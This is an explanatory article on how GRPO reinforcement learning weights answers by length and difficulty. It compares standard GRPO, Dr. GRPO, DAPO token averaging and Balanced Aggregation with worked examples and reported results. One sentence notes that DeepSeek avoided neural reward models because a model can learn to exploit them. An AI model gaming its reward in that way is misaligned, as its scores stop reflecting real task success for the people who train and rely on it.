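# Using response length and question difficulty to reweight advantages in GRPO training of reasoning models

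## How GRPO learns from a group of answers

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working before they answer. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model's attempts at a question are scored and training makes each attempt more or less likely according to its score. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard algorithm for this training, samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

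Some of these comparisons are more useful than others. A question that the model nearly always solves leaves little room for improvement, and a very long correct answer may reflect careful checking or rambling. Researchers have therefore proposed multiplying GRPO's signal by weights that depend on how long the answers are and how often they are right. Some proposals favour questions on which long answers succeed, while others favour short correct answers, so they can't all be right about length. Judging between them requires knowing exactly what the weights multiply.

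### Checking the answers

*Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for refining language models after their initial training, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Developers had usually trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. RLVR replaces that network with a checking program. For a school maths problem, the program extracts the final number from the model's answer and compares it with the known solution. For an instruction with a testable constraint, it checks whether the answer meets the constraint. A correct answer gets a fixed reward, and any other answer gets zero.

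In most descriptions, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This single reward applies to the whole response, which includes both the reasoning and the final answer. A response can therefore receive 1 despite a flawed derivation, or 0 because of a slip in the last line of a sound one. Length does not affect the reward unless a designer includes it.

### From rewards to advantages

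A raw reward is a poor guide to how much to reinforce a response, because a correct answer is more informative on a question the model usually fails than on one it always solves. Reinforcement learning therefore subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward on that question, and calls the difference the advantage. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows why the expected reward serves as the reference point. The advantage is then positive when a choice does better than the model's average from the same position and negative when it does worse. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the sampled choice can make training much less noisy without changing its average direction.

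Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that *Tulu 3* used, estimates the baseline with another large network, the critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, dropped the critic. For each question $q$, GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses, $o_1$ to $o_G$, and uses their average reward as the baseline. If $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\mu)^2}.$$

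With rewards of 0 and 1, the mean $\mu$ is the share of responses that are correct. This success rate, $p$, indicates how hard the question is for the model at that moment. The standard deviation $\sigma$ equals $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* describes $\sigma$ as a measure of how much the answers disagree, which is largest when they split evenly between right and wrong and zero when they all agree.

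Take a group of eight responses to one question. Three are correct, with lengths of 300, 420 and 900 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Five are wrong, with lengths of 500, 600, 650, 700 and 800 tokens. The success rate is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.375 \times 0.625} = 0.484$. Each correct response has an advantage of $(1-0.375)/0.484 = +1.291$, and each wrong one has $(0-0.375)/0.484 = -0.775$. The three positive values and the five negative ones add up to zero, as they must after the subtraction of the mean. (Code that divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$ inside the standard deviation gets +1.208 and −0.725, with the same ratio between them.)

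The correct responses in this group average 540 tokens and the wrong ones 650, yet the longest response is correct. Plain GRPO gives the 900-token correct response the same advantage as the 300-token one. The weighting methods disagree about whether it should.

Now suppose all eight responses had been correct. The mean would be 1, so every reward's difference from it would be zero. The same happens when all eight are wrong. (The standard deviation is also zero, so code typically adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Reweighting can't change this, because any weight times zero is zero. Such groups are common. If the model solves a question one time in ten, eight attempts will all fail with probability $0.9^8$, or 43%. A weight meant to favour very hard questions therefore has an effect only when at least one attempt succeeds.

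### The training objective

GRPO then adjusts the model to increase the following quantity, the objective in *DeepSeekMath*:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\frac{u_{i,t}}{G\,|o_i|}\right],\qquad u_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters, $|o_i|$ is the length of response $i$ in tokens, $t$ indexes those tokens, and $u_{i,t}$ is the contribution of token $t$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions and sampled groups. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability the current model assigns to token $t$, given the question and the preceding tokens, divided by the probability the model assigned when it produced the response, so it starts at 1.

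The clip function limits how far one batch of samples can move the model. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token in a correct response stops contributing to the gradient once it is 20% more probable than when it was sampled, and a token in a wrong response stops once it is 20% less probable. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch of samples, so the ratio was always 1 and clipping had no effect.

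The last term, $D_{i,t}$, estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has drifted from a fixed reference copy. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty. *DeepSeekMath* used $\beta = 0.04$, but many later RLVR recipes leave the term out.

When the ratio is 1 and the KL term is absent, each token of response $i$ moves the parameters in the direction that makes that token more probable, scaled by $A_i/(G|o_i|)$. Every token in a response has the same advantage, so in the 900-token success, a false start that the model later abandons receives the same +1.291 as the step that solved the problem. GRPO cannot distinguish useful tokens from padding, which is one reason length is hard to use as a signal.

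*DeepSeekMath* scored 64 responses per question with a learned reward model rather than a checker, so the first use of GRPO was not strictly RLVR. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues write in the 2026 version of *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that the pairing of GRPO with rule-based rewards came with DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, and that its developers avoided neural reward models in large-scale reasoning training because a model can learn to exploit them.

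### Where length and difficulty can enter

A designer can use length or difficulty at four points in this procedure, all of which are among the design choices that Wang and colleagues list.

The earliest step that can take difficulty into account is the choice of questions. A trainer can drop questions that are too easy, or draw hard ones more often. On average, drawing a question twice as often is similar to doubling its weight, but selection can also avoid groups that produce no signal. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests a variant that keeps a running estimate of each question's standard deviation and draws questions in proportion to it, so that questions the model always solves or always fails rarely come up. The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve 68% of its training questions. The variant ended at 87.1% on those questions,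 against 85.9% for ordinary GRPO. The gain is small, and results varied by about 0.6 points across the three runs of each method. It was also measured on questions seen in training. But it came from the contrast between solved and unsolved questions, which no multiplier can exploit.

Length can also enter through the reward, for example as a penalty that subtracts a small amount $\lambda$ for every token. GRPO then normalizes this penalty along with the rest of the reward, using the group's mean and standard deviation. Suppose the three correct responses above formed a group of their own. Under a plain 0-or-1 reward, they would all have zero advantage. With the penalty, the 300-, 420- and 900-token responses get advantages of +0.926, +0.463 and −1.389. These values are the same however small $\lambda$ is, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. So when all the answers in a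 group are correct, even a tiny penalty fully determines their advantages, and correct answers longer than the group's average get negative ones.

A third option is to leave the reward alone and multiply the advantage after GRPO has computed it. A positive multiplier never changes an advantage's sign, so a correct response in a mixed group is still reinforced, only more or less strongly. Multiplying $A_i$ by $w$ also multiplies the whole clipped term by $w$ and leaves the 20% clipping boundaries unchanged.

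Finally, response length affects training through how the loss (the objective with its sign reversed) is averaged. The original GRPO uses sequence averaging, which averages over the tokens within each response and then over responses, producing the factor $1/|o_i|$. DAPO, a 2025 variant, uses token averaging, which pools all the tokens in the group. Both methods make the weighting depend on length, and GRPO's division by $\sigma$ makes it depend on difficulty, so even plain GRPO already weights by both.

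### Question weights and response weights

Two multipliers can use the same information about length and still do quite different things. A question weight multiplies the advantages of every response to one question by the same number. A response weight differs between responses to the same question. The example group shows the effect of each:

| | Correct, 300 tokens | Correct, 420 and 900 tokens | Each wrong response | Sum over the group |
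|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weight | +1.291 | +1.291 | −0.775 | 0 |
| Question weight of 2 | +2.582 | +2.582 | −1.549 | 0 |
| Response weight of 2 on the 300-token answer | +2.582 | +1.291 | −0.775 | +1.291 |

The question weight makes this question count for more relative to the others in the batch, but it does not change the relative advantages of its eight answers. This is true even if the weight is calculated from the answers' lengths. For example, if a rule doubled the weight of any question whose correct answers are long, the 900-token correct answer would still have the same advantage as the 300-token one. The weight could affect length only indirectly, by changing which kinds of question the training emphasises.

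A response weight changes the preference among the answers. In the table, the short correct answer counts twice as much as the long correct ones, and the advantages no longer sum to zero.

In *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) work out how the imbalance affects tokens that several responses share. Suppose all eight answers open with the same sentence. If every response has equal weight, the pushes on those opening tokens cancel exactly, as they should, because the opening did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. With the response weights in the table, a net push of +1.291 remains, so training reinforces the opening regardless of its merit. The practical effect may be modest, because the model probably already assigns a probability near 1 to an opening that appears in all eight samples, and the gradient for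 such tokens is small.

*Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, argues that losing the zero sum can destabilize training. According to the paper, the zero sum keeps the gradient's variance down, and coefficients that differ between responses can make it grow sharply. Its method therefore rescales the weights to preserve the sum. Fontana and colleagues are less concerned, noting that a designer may want such a bias, for instance to control verbosity. Their view seems better, because a response weight is a deliberate preference among answers and should be judged on whether that preference is a good one.

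### Why only the ratios between weights matter

It would be natural to suppose that doubling every advantage makes the model learn twice as fast. With AdamW, the usual optimiser for this kind of training, it makes almost no difference. Fontana and colleagues set out the proof in January 2026. Leaving aside weight decay, which does not depend on the gradient, AdamW changes each parameter by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\delta},$$

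where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\hat m$ is a running average of recent gradients, $\hat v$ is a running average of their squares, and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiply every advantage by $\phi$ and, without a KL term, every gradient grows by $\phi$ too. Then $\hat m$ grows by $\phi$ and $\hat v$ by $\phi^2$, so the square root grows by $\phi$ and the factor cancels.

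REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), an older method, computes each response's baseline from the other responses only and does not divide by the standard deviation. In the example group, a correct response scores $1 - 2/7 = 0.714$, compared with 0.625 when the baseline includes the response itself, and a wrong one scores −0.429 instead of −0.375. In every group of eight, including a response in its own baseline multiplies its score by exactly 7/8, so the two baselines are nearly interchangeable under AdamW.

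The scale of the advantages doesn't cancel when the KL penalty is active, because larger advantages make the penalty relatively weaker. It also doesn't cancel when the gradients are so small that $\delta$ is no longer negligible. PyTorch, a common software library, sets $\delta$ to $10^{-8}$, but Fontana and colleagues point out that some reinforcement learning code uses $10^{-5}$ and that papers often don't report the value.

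Ge and colleagues observe that a multiplier that changes during training does not cancel completely either. At the common settings, which those experiments used, the running average $\hat m$ reflects roughly the last ten steps, while the running average $\hat v$ reflects roughly the last thousand. If the gradient were steady and all the weights suddenly doubled, the steps would still be about 1.86 times their old size fifty updates later. Reasoning runs often last only a few hundred updates, so an upward drift in the average weight can act as a hidden increase in the learning rate.

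Their experiments provide a rough check on how much this matters. One version of GRPO divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch and another did not divide at all, so the two differed only by a factor shared by all questions in a batch. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the version with division scored 1.0 to 1.6 points higher on three tests, but with a 7-billion-parameter model it scored 0.7 points lower. These differences fit the theory well enough, since they are small, go in opposite directions and are not far above the variation between runs.

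It is therefore of little use to know that a method gives hard questions a weight of 2 without knowing the weight of the easy ones. Weights of 2 and 1 produce nearly the same training as weights of 1 and 0.5, and a weight of 2 for every question amounts to no weighting. Because AdamW rescales the total gradient, giving one question more weight also reduces the influence of the others in its batch.

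## The length and difficulty weights already inside GRPO

GRPO's built-in weights drew attention because the answers of one model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, kept getting longer during training. The Chinese company DeepSeek described the model in *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025). It had applied GRPO directly to a base model, which had only learned to continue text, without first training it on worked examples of reasoning. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the response followed a simple format. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Responses also grew steadily, eventually to thousands of tokens, although the reward did not include a term for length.

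DeepSeek took the growth in response length as a sign of improving reasoning. Its paper describes a model that learned to use "more thinking time" and connects the longer responses with behaviours such as checking a result or trying a second approach. Other groups soon reproduced the growth, and many researchers interpreted it the same way.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, March 2025) points out that GRPO divides by the length of each response and by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Both divisions act as weights, though nobody chose them for their effect on length or difficulty. The paper's modified algorithm, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), removes both.

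### Dividing by response length

Sequence averaging gives each response a fixed total, its advantage, and spreads that total evenly over its tokens. The longer the response, the less each token gets. In the example group of eight, the pushes on individual tokens come out as follows (in thousandths, leaving out the factor of 1/8 that all of them share):

| Response | Advantage | Push on each token |
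|---|---|---|
| Correct, 300 tokens | +1.291 | +4.30 |
| Correct, 420 tokens | +1.291 | +3.07 |
| Correct, 900 tokens | +1.291 | +1.43 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | −0.775 | −1.55 |
| Wrong, 650 tokens | −0.775 | −1.19 |
| Wrong, 800 tokens | −0.775 | −0.97 |

Each token in the 300-token correct answer is reinforced three times as strongly as a token in the 900-token one. Among the wrong answers, each token in the 800-token response is penalised five-eighths as strongly as a token in the 500-token one. The factor $1/|o_i|$ therefore acts as a response weight that favours shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones.

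The effect of these numbers on the length of future answers is easiest to see in the last token, a special token that ends every complete response. *Recent reasoning research*, a review by the researcher Nathan Lambert in the newsletter Interconnects, uses this token to explain the bias. If a group contains correct answers of 10 and 1,000 tokens, training raises the probability of stopping a hundred times more strongly after the short answer than after the long one. When answers are wrong, training lowers the probability of stopping where they did. In the example group, it does so less strongly for the 800-token answer than for the 500-token one.

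These two tendencies have opposite effects on length, so the average answer may not get longer. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that the bias should lengthen answers while most of them are wrong and shorten them once most are right. They expect the effect in GRPO itself to be "not very significant", because the positive and negative advantages in a group balance.

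Liu, Yin and colleagues trained a model that handles both images and text with GRPO and with Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), changing only the loss function. GSPO computes and clips one probability ratio for the whole response instead of one per token. Answers grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO, even though both methods average over each response's tokens, which suggests that this averaging alone does not determine the direction of the change. They attribute the shortening to clipping, which in their GSPO runs removed more of the signal from wrong answers than from correct ones, so the preference for short correct answers dominated.

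The objective in *DeepSeek-R1* does not divide by response length. It uses the probability of the whole response, so without clipping, its gradient would weight every token by the full advantage. *DeepSeekMath*, which *DeepSeek-R1* cites for the algorithm, does include the division. The published formulas therefore don't show which version DeepSeek's training code used, and the proposed explanation of R1-Zero's growth depends on it.

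### Dividing by the standard deviation

The other division produces a question weight, because the standard deviation is the same for all the answers in a group. Suppose $k$ of the $G$ responses are correct. The standard deviation is then $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, so each correct response has an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and each wrong one has $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. Multiplying the first by $k$ gives $\sqrt{k(G-k)}$ for the correct side. The wrong side comes to the same amount with the opposite sign. Ignoring signs, the total for the question is

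$$T_{\text{divided}} = 2\sqrt{k(G-k)}, \qquad\text{against}\qquad T_{\text{undivided}} = \frac{2k(G-k)}{G}$$

if the advantage is only the reward minus the group's mean. For groups of eight:

| Correct out of 8 | Total with division | Relative to an even split | Total without division | Relative to an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 1 or 7 | 5.29 | 66% | 1.75 | 44% |
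| 2 or 6 | 6.93 | 87% | 3.00 | 75% |
| 3 or 5 | 7.75 | 97% | 3.75 | 94% |
| 4 | 8.00 | 100% | 4.00 | 100% |

The percentages are the columns to read, because AdamW largely cancels any factor common to all questions.

Liu and colleagues object that GRPO gives too much weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model, while other writers object that it gives them too little. Both are right, relative to different baselines. Dividing by the standard deviation raises the weight of a question with one success in eight from 44% to 66% of the weight of an evenly split question. GRPO therefore overweights that question compared with the undivided version, but underweights it compared with a rule that gives all mixed groups equal weight.

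On very easy and very hard questions, only the responses with the rarer result get larger advantages than they would in an even split. With one success in eight, the correct response has an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for each correct response in an even split, but each of the seven wrong responses has only −0.38. The average size of the advantages in that group is 0.66, which is smaller than in an even split. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, misses this distinction when it states that very easy and very hard questions get larger advantages than evenly split ones.

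If a question's weight is measured by the sum of its squared advantages instead of their absolute values, every mixed group of eight gets exactly 8, because dividing by the standard deviation fixes the average square at 1. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) uses a measure that behaves this way, the distance the model would have to move to become optimal under the reward and a strong KL penalty. With the raw reward, this distance is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate. After standardization it is, to a first approximation, the same for every question that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

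For the actual training step, the sum of sizes is the more direct measure. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* proves that, leaving length averaging aside, GRPO's update for one question equals $\sigma$ times a contrast, the average gradient direction of the correct responses minus that of the wrong ones. Without the division, the factor is $\sigma^2$. The totals in the table are these factors multiplied by $2G$. (The contrast itself varies from question to question, so the totals give the size of the coefficient and not the exact size of the update.)

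#### What the division makes GRPO maximise

Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards is a bias only relative to some objective. Liu and colleagues use the average success rate over all questions, so a gain of one percentage point counts the same at any starting success rate. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO instead approximately maximises the average of $\arcsin(\sqrt{p})$, where $p$ is the success rate on a question. This curve is steep near 0 and 1, so an improvement from 1% to 2% raises it by 0.042, about four times as much as the 0.010 from an improvement from 50% to 51%.

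*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* applies the formulas to Big-Math, a realistic mix of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates. The division raises the share of the objective's gradient that falls on extreme questions from 13.9% to 24.7%.

Small groups weaken the effect on hard questions because many groups contain no correct answer. In the limit of very large groups, a question that the model solves 5% of the time gets an update 44% as large as that of a question it solves half the time, assuming the same contrast between right and wrong answers. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the figure is 19%. With groups of eight, averaged over all possible outcomes, the figures are 25% with the division and 19% without it, so the hard question loses most of the extra weight that the arcsine formula predicts.

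*Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) sampled eight responses to each problem in two widely used training sets. Only 46.9% of the problems in one set and 27.1% in the other received both right and wrong answers. For the remaining problems, keeping or removing the division makes no difference.

#### Whether to remove it

The argument for dividing by the standard deviation is that it gives more weight to rare successes. Interconnects credits Lambert's colleague Costa Huang with the example of a model that fails a question nine times and solves it once. That success may be what the model most needs to learn from. With the division, its advantage is 3, three times that of a correct answer in an even split. Without the division, it is 0.9, only 1.8 times as much. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* simulates 6,000 questions, treating each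 as a single adjustable success probability. GRPO improves on the hardest questions, while the version without the division stalls on them. A real model uses one set of parameters for all questions, so progress on easier ones may help with harder ones, which the simulation cannot represent.

Shen and colleagues add that Dr. GRPO's gradients are less biased but noisier. However, dividing by a small standard deviation can magnify errors in the reward. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved results when a learned reward model gave graded, noisy scores, but made little difference when the rewards were sparse and free of noise. Rewards in RLVR are mostly of the second kind, although checkers do make mistakes.

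The criticism is useful because it shows that standardization already includes a difficulty weight, so any new weight multiplies it. It doesn't show that the undivided weights are correct or that GRPO's are wrong. A designer who cares most about the hardest questions might well want a steeper weighting than either, and several methods set one deliberately.

### Training without the two divisions

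Dr. GRPO uses the reward minus the group's mean as the advantage, and it divides the loss by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of by the response's own length. The constant affects only the overall scale, so in the example group each token's weight is proportional to +0.625 in a correct answer and −0.375 in a wrong one, regardless of the response's length.

Liu and colleagues call the result unbiased because its average gradient is the gradient of the expected reward, apart from a constant factor and the effect of clipping. Longer responses still have more influence under Dr. GRPO. The 900-token correct answer has three times as many equally weighted tokens as the 300-token one, so its total weight is three times as large. Sequence averaging would instead give the two answers equal total weight. Researchers still dispute which kinds of averaging should be called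 neutral.

In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model from Alibaba, on questions from the MATH training set with the usual 0-or-1 reward. They used ordinary GRPO in one run and Dr. GRPO in the other. During training, they tested both models on five sets of mathematics problems, including AIME 2024.

At first, reward and response length rose together in both the GRPO and Dr. GRPO runs. Later, as the improvement in reward slowed, only GRPO's responses kept getting longer. On the test problems, the two models had similar accuracy, but Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter. This fits the length-bias account well, since the extra length that Dr. GRPO avoided brought no visible benefit, and much of it was in wrong answers.

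The comparison removed both divisions together, so it cannot show how much of the difference came from each. It also used a small model. Interconnects points out that the paper does not show better final performance, which is what most developers want from a new algorithm. Shorter answers at equal accuracy are still a gain in efficiency, because every generated token takes computation. But the experiment is not evidence that GRPO's built-in weights make models reason worse.

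A second comparison used Llama-3.2-3B, a base model from Meta that is weak at mathematics. Liu and colleagues also used two versions with extra mathematical training. One was an existing model trained further on FineMath, a collection of mathematical text. They made the other by training the FineMath version further on questions joined to their answers. Reinforcement learning with Dr. GRPO raised the average score on the five tests from 3.3% to 6.8% for the original model, from 6.0% to 14.8% for the FineMath version, and from 0.1% to 20.7% for the version trained on questions and answers. When they compared the two algorithms on Llama, accuracy and response length rose together under GRPO, which could easily have been mistaken for the model discovering long reasoning, as R1-Zero seemed to have done. Much of the increase in length disappeared with Dr. GRPO.

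Developers can also adopt the two changes separately. The training software TRL offers Dr. GRPO's constant divisor as an option. *ENIGMA* (2025), a paper on training models for reasoning and alignment, uses this option to remove the length bias but still divides by the group's standard deviation to make training more stable. This combination is sensible given the arguments about rare successes.

### How much of the lengthening was an artefact?

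Liu and colleagues examined five open-source projects that implement PPO for language models (TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero) and found that all five divide the loss by response length, although PPO's objective sums over tokens and contains no such division. The last two are attempts to reproduce R1-Zero, and their responses grew longer during training. A defender of GRPO might cite this as evidence that responses lengthen even without the length bias, but these implementations have the bias too.

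The authors suspect that the practice came from pretraining, where software packs text into fixed-size blocks, so dividing by length means dividing by a constant. In reinforcement learning, response lengths vary, so the same code applies a weight that depends on length. Interconnects partly defends the practice: averaging within each response had long been standard, and it can stop one very unusual token from dominating a batch when a KL penalty is active. Few people had cared about its effect on length before reasoning models.

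PPO and GRPO also differ in where they apply the KL penalty. PPO usually subtracts it from the reward at every token, so a longer response accumulates a larger penalty. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that this may stop responses from lengthening. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss instead. Comparing length curves between the two algorithms therefore can't reliably isolate any single cause.

*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence from training Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. Under GRPO, correct answers became slightly longer, while wrong answers first shortened and then lengthened substantially. Length stayed roughly constant under a simpler method that reinforces correct answers and ignores wrong ones. When the researchers added the wrong answers back, responses lengthened again.

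These runs suggest that the training signal from wrong answers contributes to the extra length. They don't isolate the effect of weighting that signal by length, because ignoring wrong answers removes the whole signal and not only the factor $1/|o_i|$. The model trained only on correct answers kept a constant length but solved fewer of the Countdown test puzzles than the GRPO model, 53.6% compared with 71.4%. With a smaller model of 0.5 billion parameters, training only on correct answers did better, solving 44.0% compared with 37.7% for GRPO. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the extra length was useful.

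Longer wrong answers are weak evidence that GRPO's length weighting caused the extra length, because hard questions tend to produce both long answers and mistakes. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that wrong answers were much longer than correct ones in a small Qwen3 model trained with sequence averaging. But a gap in length can exist before reinforcement learning begins. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues compare R1-Zero with its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 500 MATH questions. The base model's correct answers averaged 621 characters and its wrong ones 1,039. For R1-Zero, the averages were 4,965 and 8,206.

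Correct answers therefore became 8.0 times longer and wrong ones 7.9 times longer. If the length bias had been the main cause of R1-Zero's growth in response length, wrong answers should have lengthened more than correct ones, and on these questions they did not. The comparison is rough because it leaves out responses that hit the length limit, and because after training the model failed on a different, generally harder set of questions. Even so, an eightfold increase in the length of correct answers is hard to attribute to a weight that favours short correct answers.

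The growing length of R1-Zero's correct answers still does not show that each additional check or change of approach was worthwhile. DeepSeek had highlighted an "aha moment", when the model began to write "wait" and reconsider its work much more often. Liu and colleagues found similar passages in the base model, so reinforcement learning had amplified a behavior that already existed. They took questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected on its work, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the responses with and without reflection. In nearly half of the cases, the reflective responses were no more accurate.

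After step 8,200 of R1-Zero's training, DeepSeek raised the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and average response length jumped. This suggests that the model could use the extra room on some problems, but a simpler mechanism would produce the same jump. A response cut off before its conclusion cannot earn the reward, so raising the limit lets some responses finish that would previously have scored zero, regardless of how efficiently they use their tokens.

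The criticism does not account for the lengthening that accompanied better results. Under Dr. GRPO, which removes both divisions, responses still grew while the reward was rising quickly. The reward itself can cause such growth if longer attempts succeed more often on the training questions. Liu, Yin and colleagues found that this depends strongly on the data. They trained the same image-and-text model with the same GSPO loss on two collections of questions. Responses collapsed in length on mixed science questions alone, but grew when they added competition mathematics that needed more elaborate reasoning.

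## How averaging over tokens favours some lengths

Dr. GRPO removes the division by response length. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, instead averages over all the tokens in a group, so that each token has the same weight.

*DAPO* gives two reasons for averaging over tokens instead of sequences. Sequence averaging weakens the signal from good long answers, which makes it harder for the model to learn their reasoning patterns. It also weakens the penalty for gibberish and repetition, which are common in very long answers. With token averaging, training reinforces or suppresses a pattern equally strongly in short and long responses.

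That is true only within a group. The divisor is the group's total number of tokens, so if the answers to one question average 500 tokens and the answers to another average 5,000, each token in the second group has a tenth of the weight. Code that pools the whole batch gives every token equal weight, so the question with the long answers counts ten times as much in total. Choosing between the two kinds of pooling therefore affects how questions are weighted by length, and a programmer could easily make that choice without noticing.

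ByteDance's team built *DAPO* from GRPO one change at a time, training the base model Qwen2.5-32B and testing it on AIME 2024. Token averaging raised the score from 41% to 42%. The next change, which replaces groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, raised it to 50%. One point on a 30-question exam is weak evidence of better reasoning, even averaged over 32 attempts. The team values token averaging mainly for steadier training and a healthier growth in length.

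*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) instead found that token averaging consistently produced longer responses than GRPO, and that these were not necessarily more accurate. The paper suggests that the model writes more to collect rewards at each step, but that can't be right for this kind of training, because each response gets a single reward.

*Cliff* (2026), which proposes a way to reward individual reasoning steps, includes a calculation that helps to explain why the results differ. It treats the push on a response's last token as encouragement to stop and the push on every other token as encouragement to continue. If all tokens have equal weight, the net effect favours longer responses when a group's correct answers are longer on average than its wrong ones, and shorter responses when the correct answers are shorter. The calculation is crude, since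 a token in mid-sentence has little to do with the decision to stop, but it suggests that the effect of token averaging on length depends on which answers are correct.

### Weighting each side by its mean length

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, examine the same imbalance as a flaw in the training signal. Suppose $k$ of the $G$ responses are correct. Let $\bar T_+$ be the mean length of the correct responses, $\bar T_-$ the mean length of the wrong ones, and $N$ the total number of tokens. The two sides contain $k\bar T_+$ and $(G-k)\bar T_-$ tokens. Multiplying these by the sizes of the advantages, $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and $\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$, and dividing by $N$ gives the total weights under token averaging:

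$$W_+ = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{N}\,\bar T_+, \qquad W_- = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{N}\,\bar T_-.$$

Under token averaging, the total weights of the correct and wrong answers differ only because their mean lengths differ. Under sequence averaging, the lengths cancel, and each set of answers gets a total weight of $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. In the example group of eight, the correct answers average 540 tokens and the wrong ones 650, so token averaging gives the wrong answers about 20% more total weight than the correct ones.

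Balanced Aggregation averages the tokens of the correct responses and the tokens of the wrong responses separately. It then adds the two averages with weights of $k/G$ and $(G-k)/G$, the share of responses on each side. For the example group, the three rules give these weights:

| | Sequence averaging | Token averaging | Balanced Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct responses together | +0.484 | +0.429 | +0.484 |
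| All wrong responses together | −0.484 | −0.517 | −0.484 |
| Each token, correct, 300 tokens (thousandths) | +0.538 | +0.265 | +0.299 |
| Each token, correct, 900 tokens (thousandths) | +0.179 | +0.265 | +0.299 |
| Each token, wrong, 500 tokens (thousandths) | −0.194 | −0.159 | −0.149 |
| Each token, wrong, 800 tokens (thousandths) | −0.121 | −0.159 | −0.149 |

Balanced Aggregation makes the two sides equal, as sequence averaging does, but it gives each token in the 900-token answer the same weight as each token in the 300-token one. The longer answer therefore still has three times the total weight.

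Balanced Aggregation has a drawback when all eight responses open with the same sentence. It leaves a net push of +0.152 on each opening token, and sequence averaging leaves +0.338. Under token averaging, each opening token is pushed up three times by 0.265 and down five times by 0.159, which cancels. Token averaging is therefore balanced at any position the responses share but not over the whole group, while Balanced Aggregation is balanced over the whole group but not at shared positions. A rule with one weight for correct tokens and another for wrong ones can be balanced in both senses only if correct and wrong responses have the same mean length.

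### Testing Balanced Aggregation

Huang and colleagues trained two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a limit of 2,048 tokens per response and Qwen3-1.7B with a limit of 8,192. They trained each on two sets of mathematics problems, DAPO-17k (about 17,000 problems) and Polaris (about 53,000), for 500 steps with groups of 16. Only the averaging rule changed between runs. The tests were five mathematics benchmarks and one of programming. The table gives the average accuracy over the six, in per cent, first at the best point in training and then at the last step:

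| | Sequence averaging | Token averaging | Balanced Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.78 / 34.46 | 35.95 / 33.64 | 36.34 / 34.24 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.47 / 44.81 | 48.76 / 43.60 | 49.28 / 46.95 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.05 / 31.72 | 35.39 / 32.92 | 34.23 / 33.19 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.12 / 46.14 | 48.42 / 43.49 | 48.79 / 46.40 |

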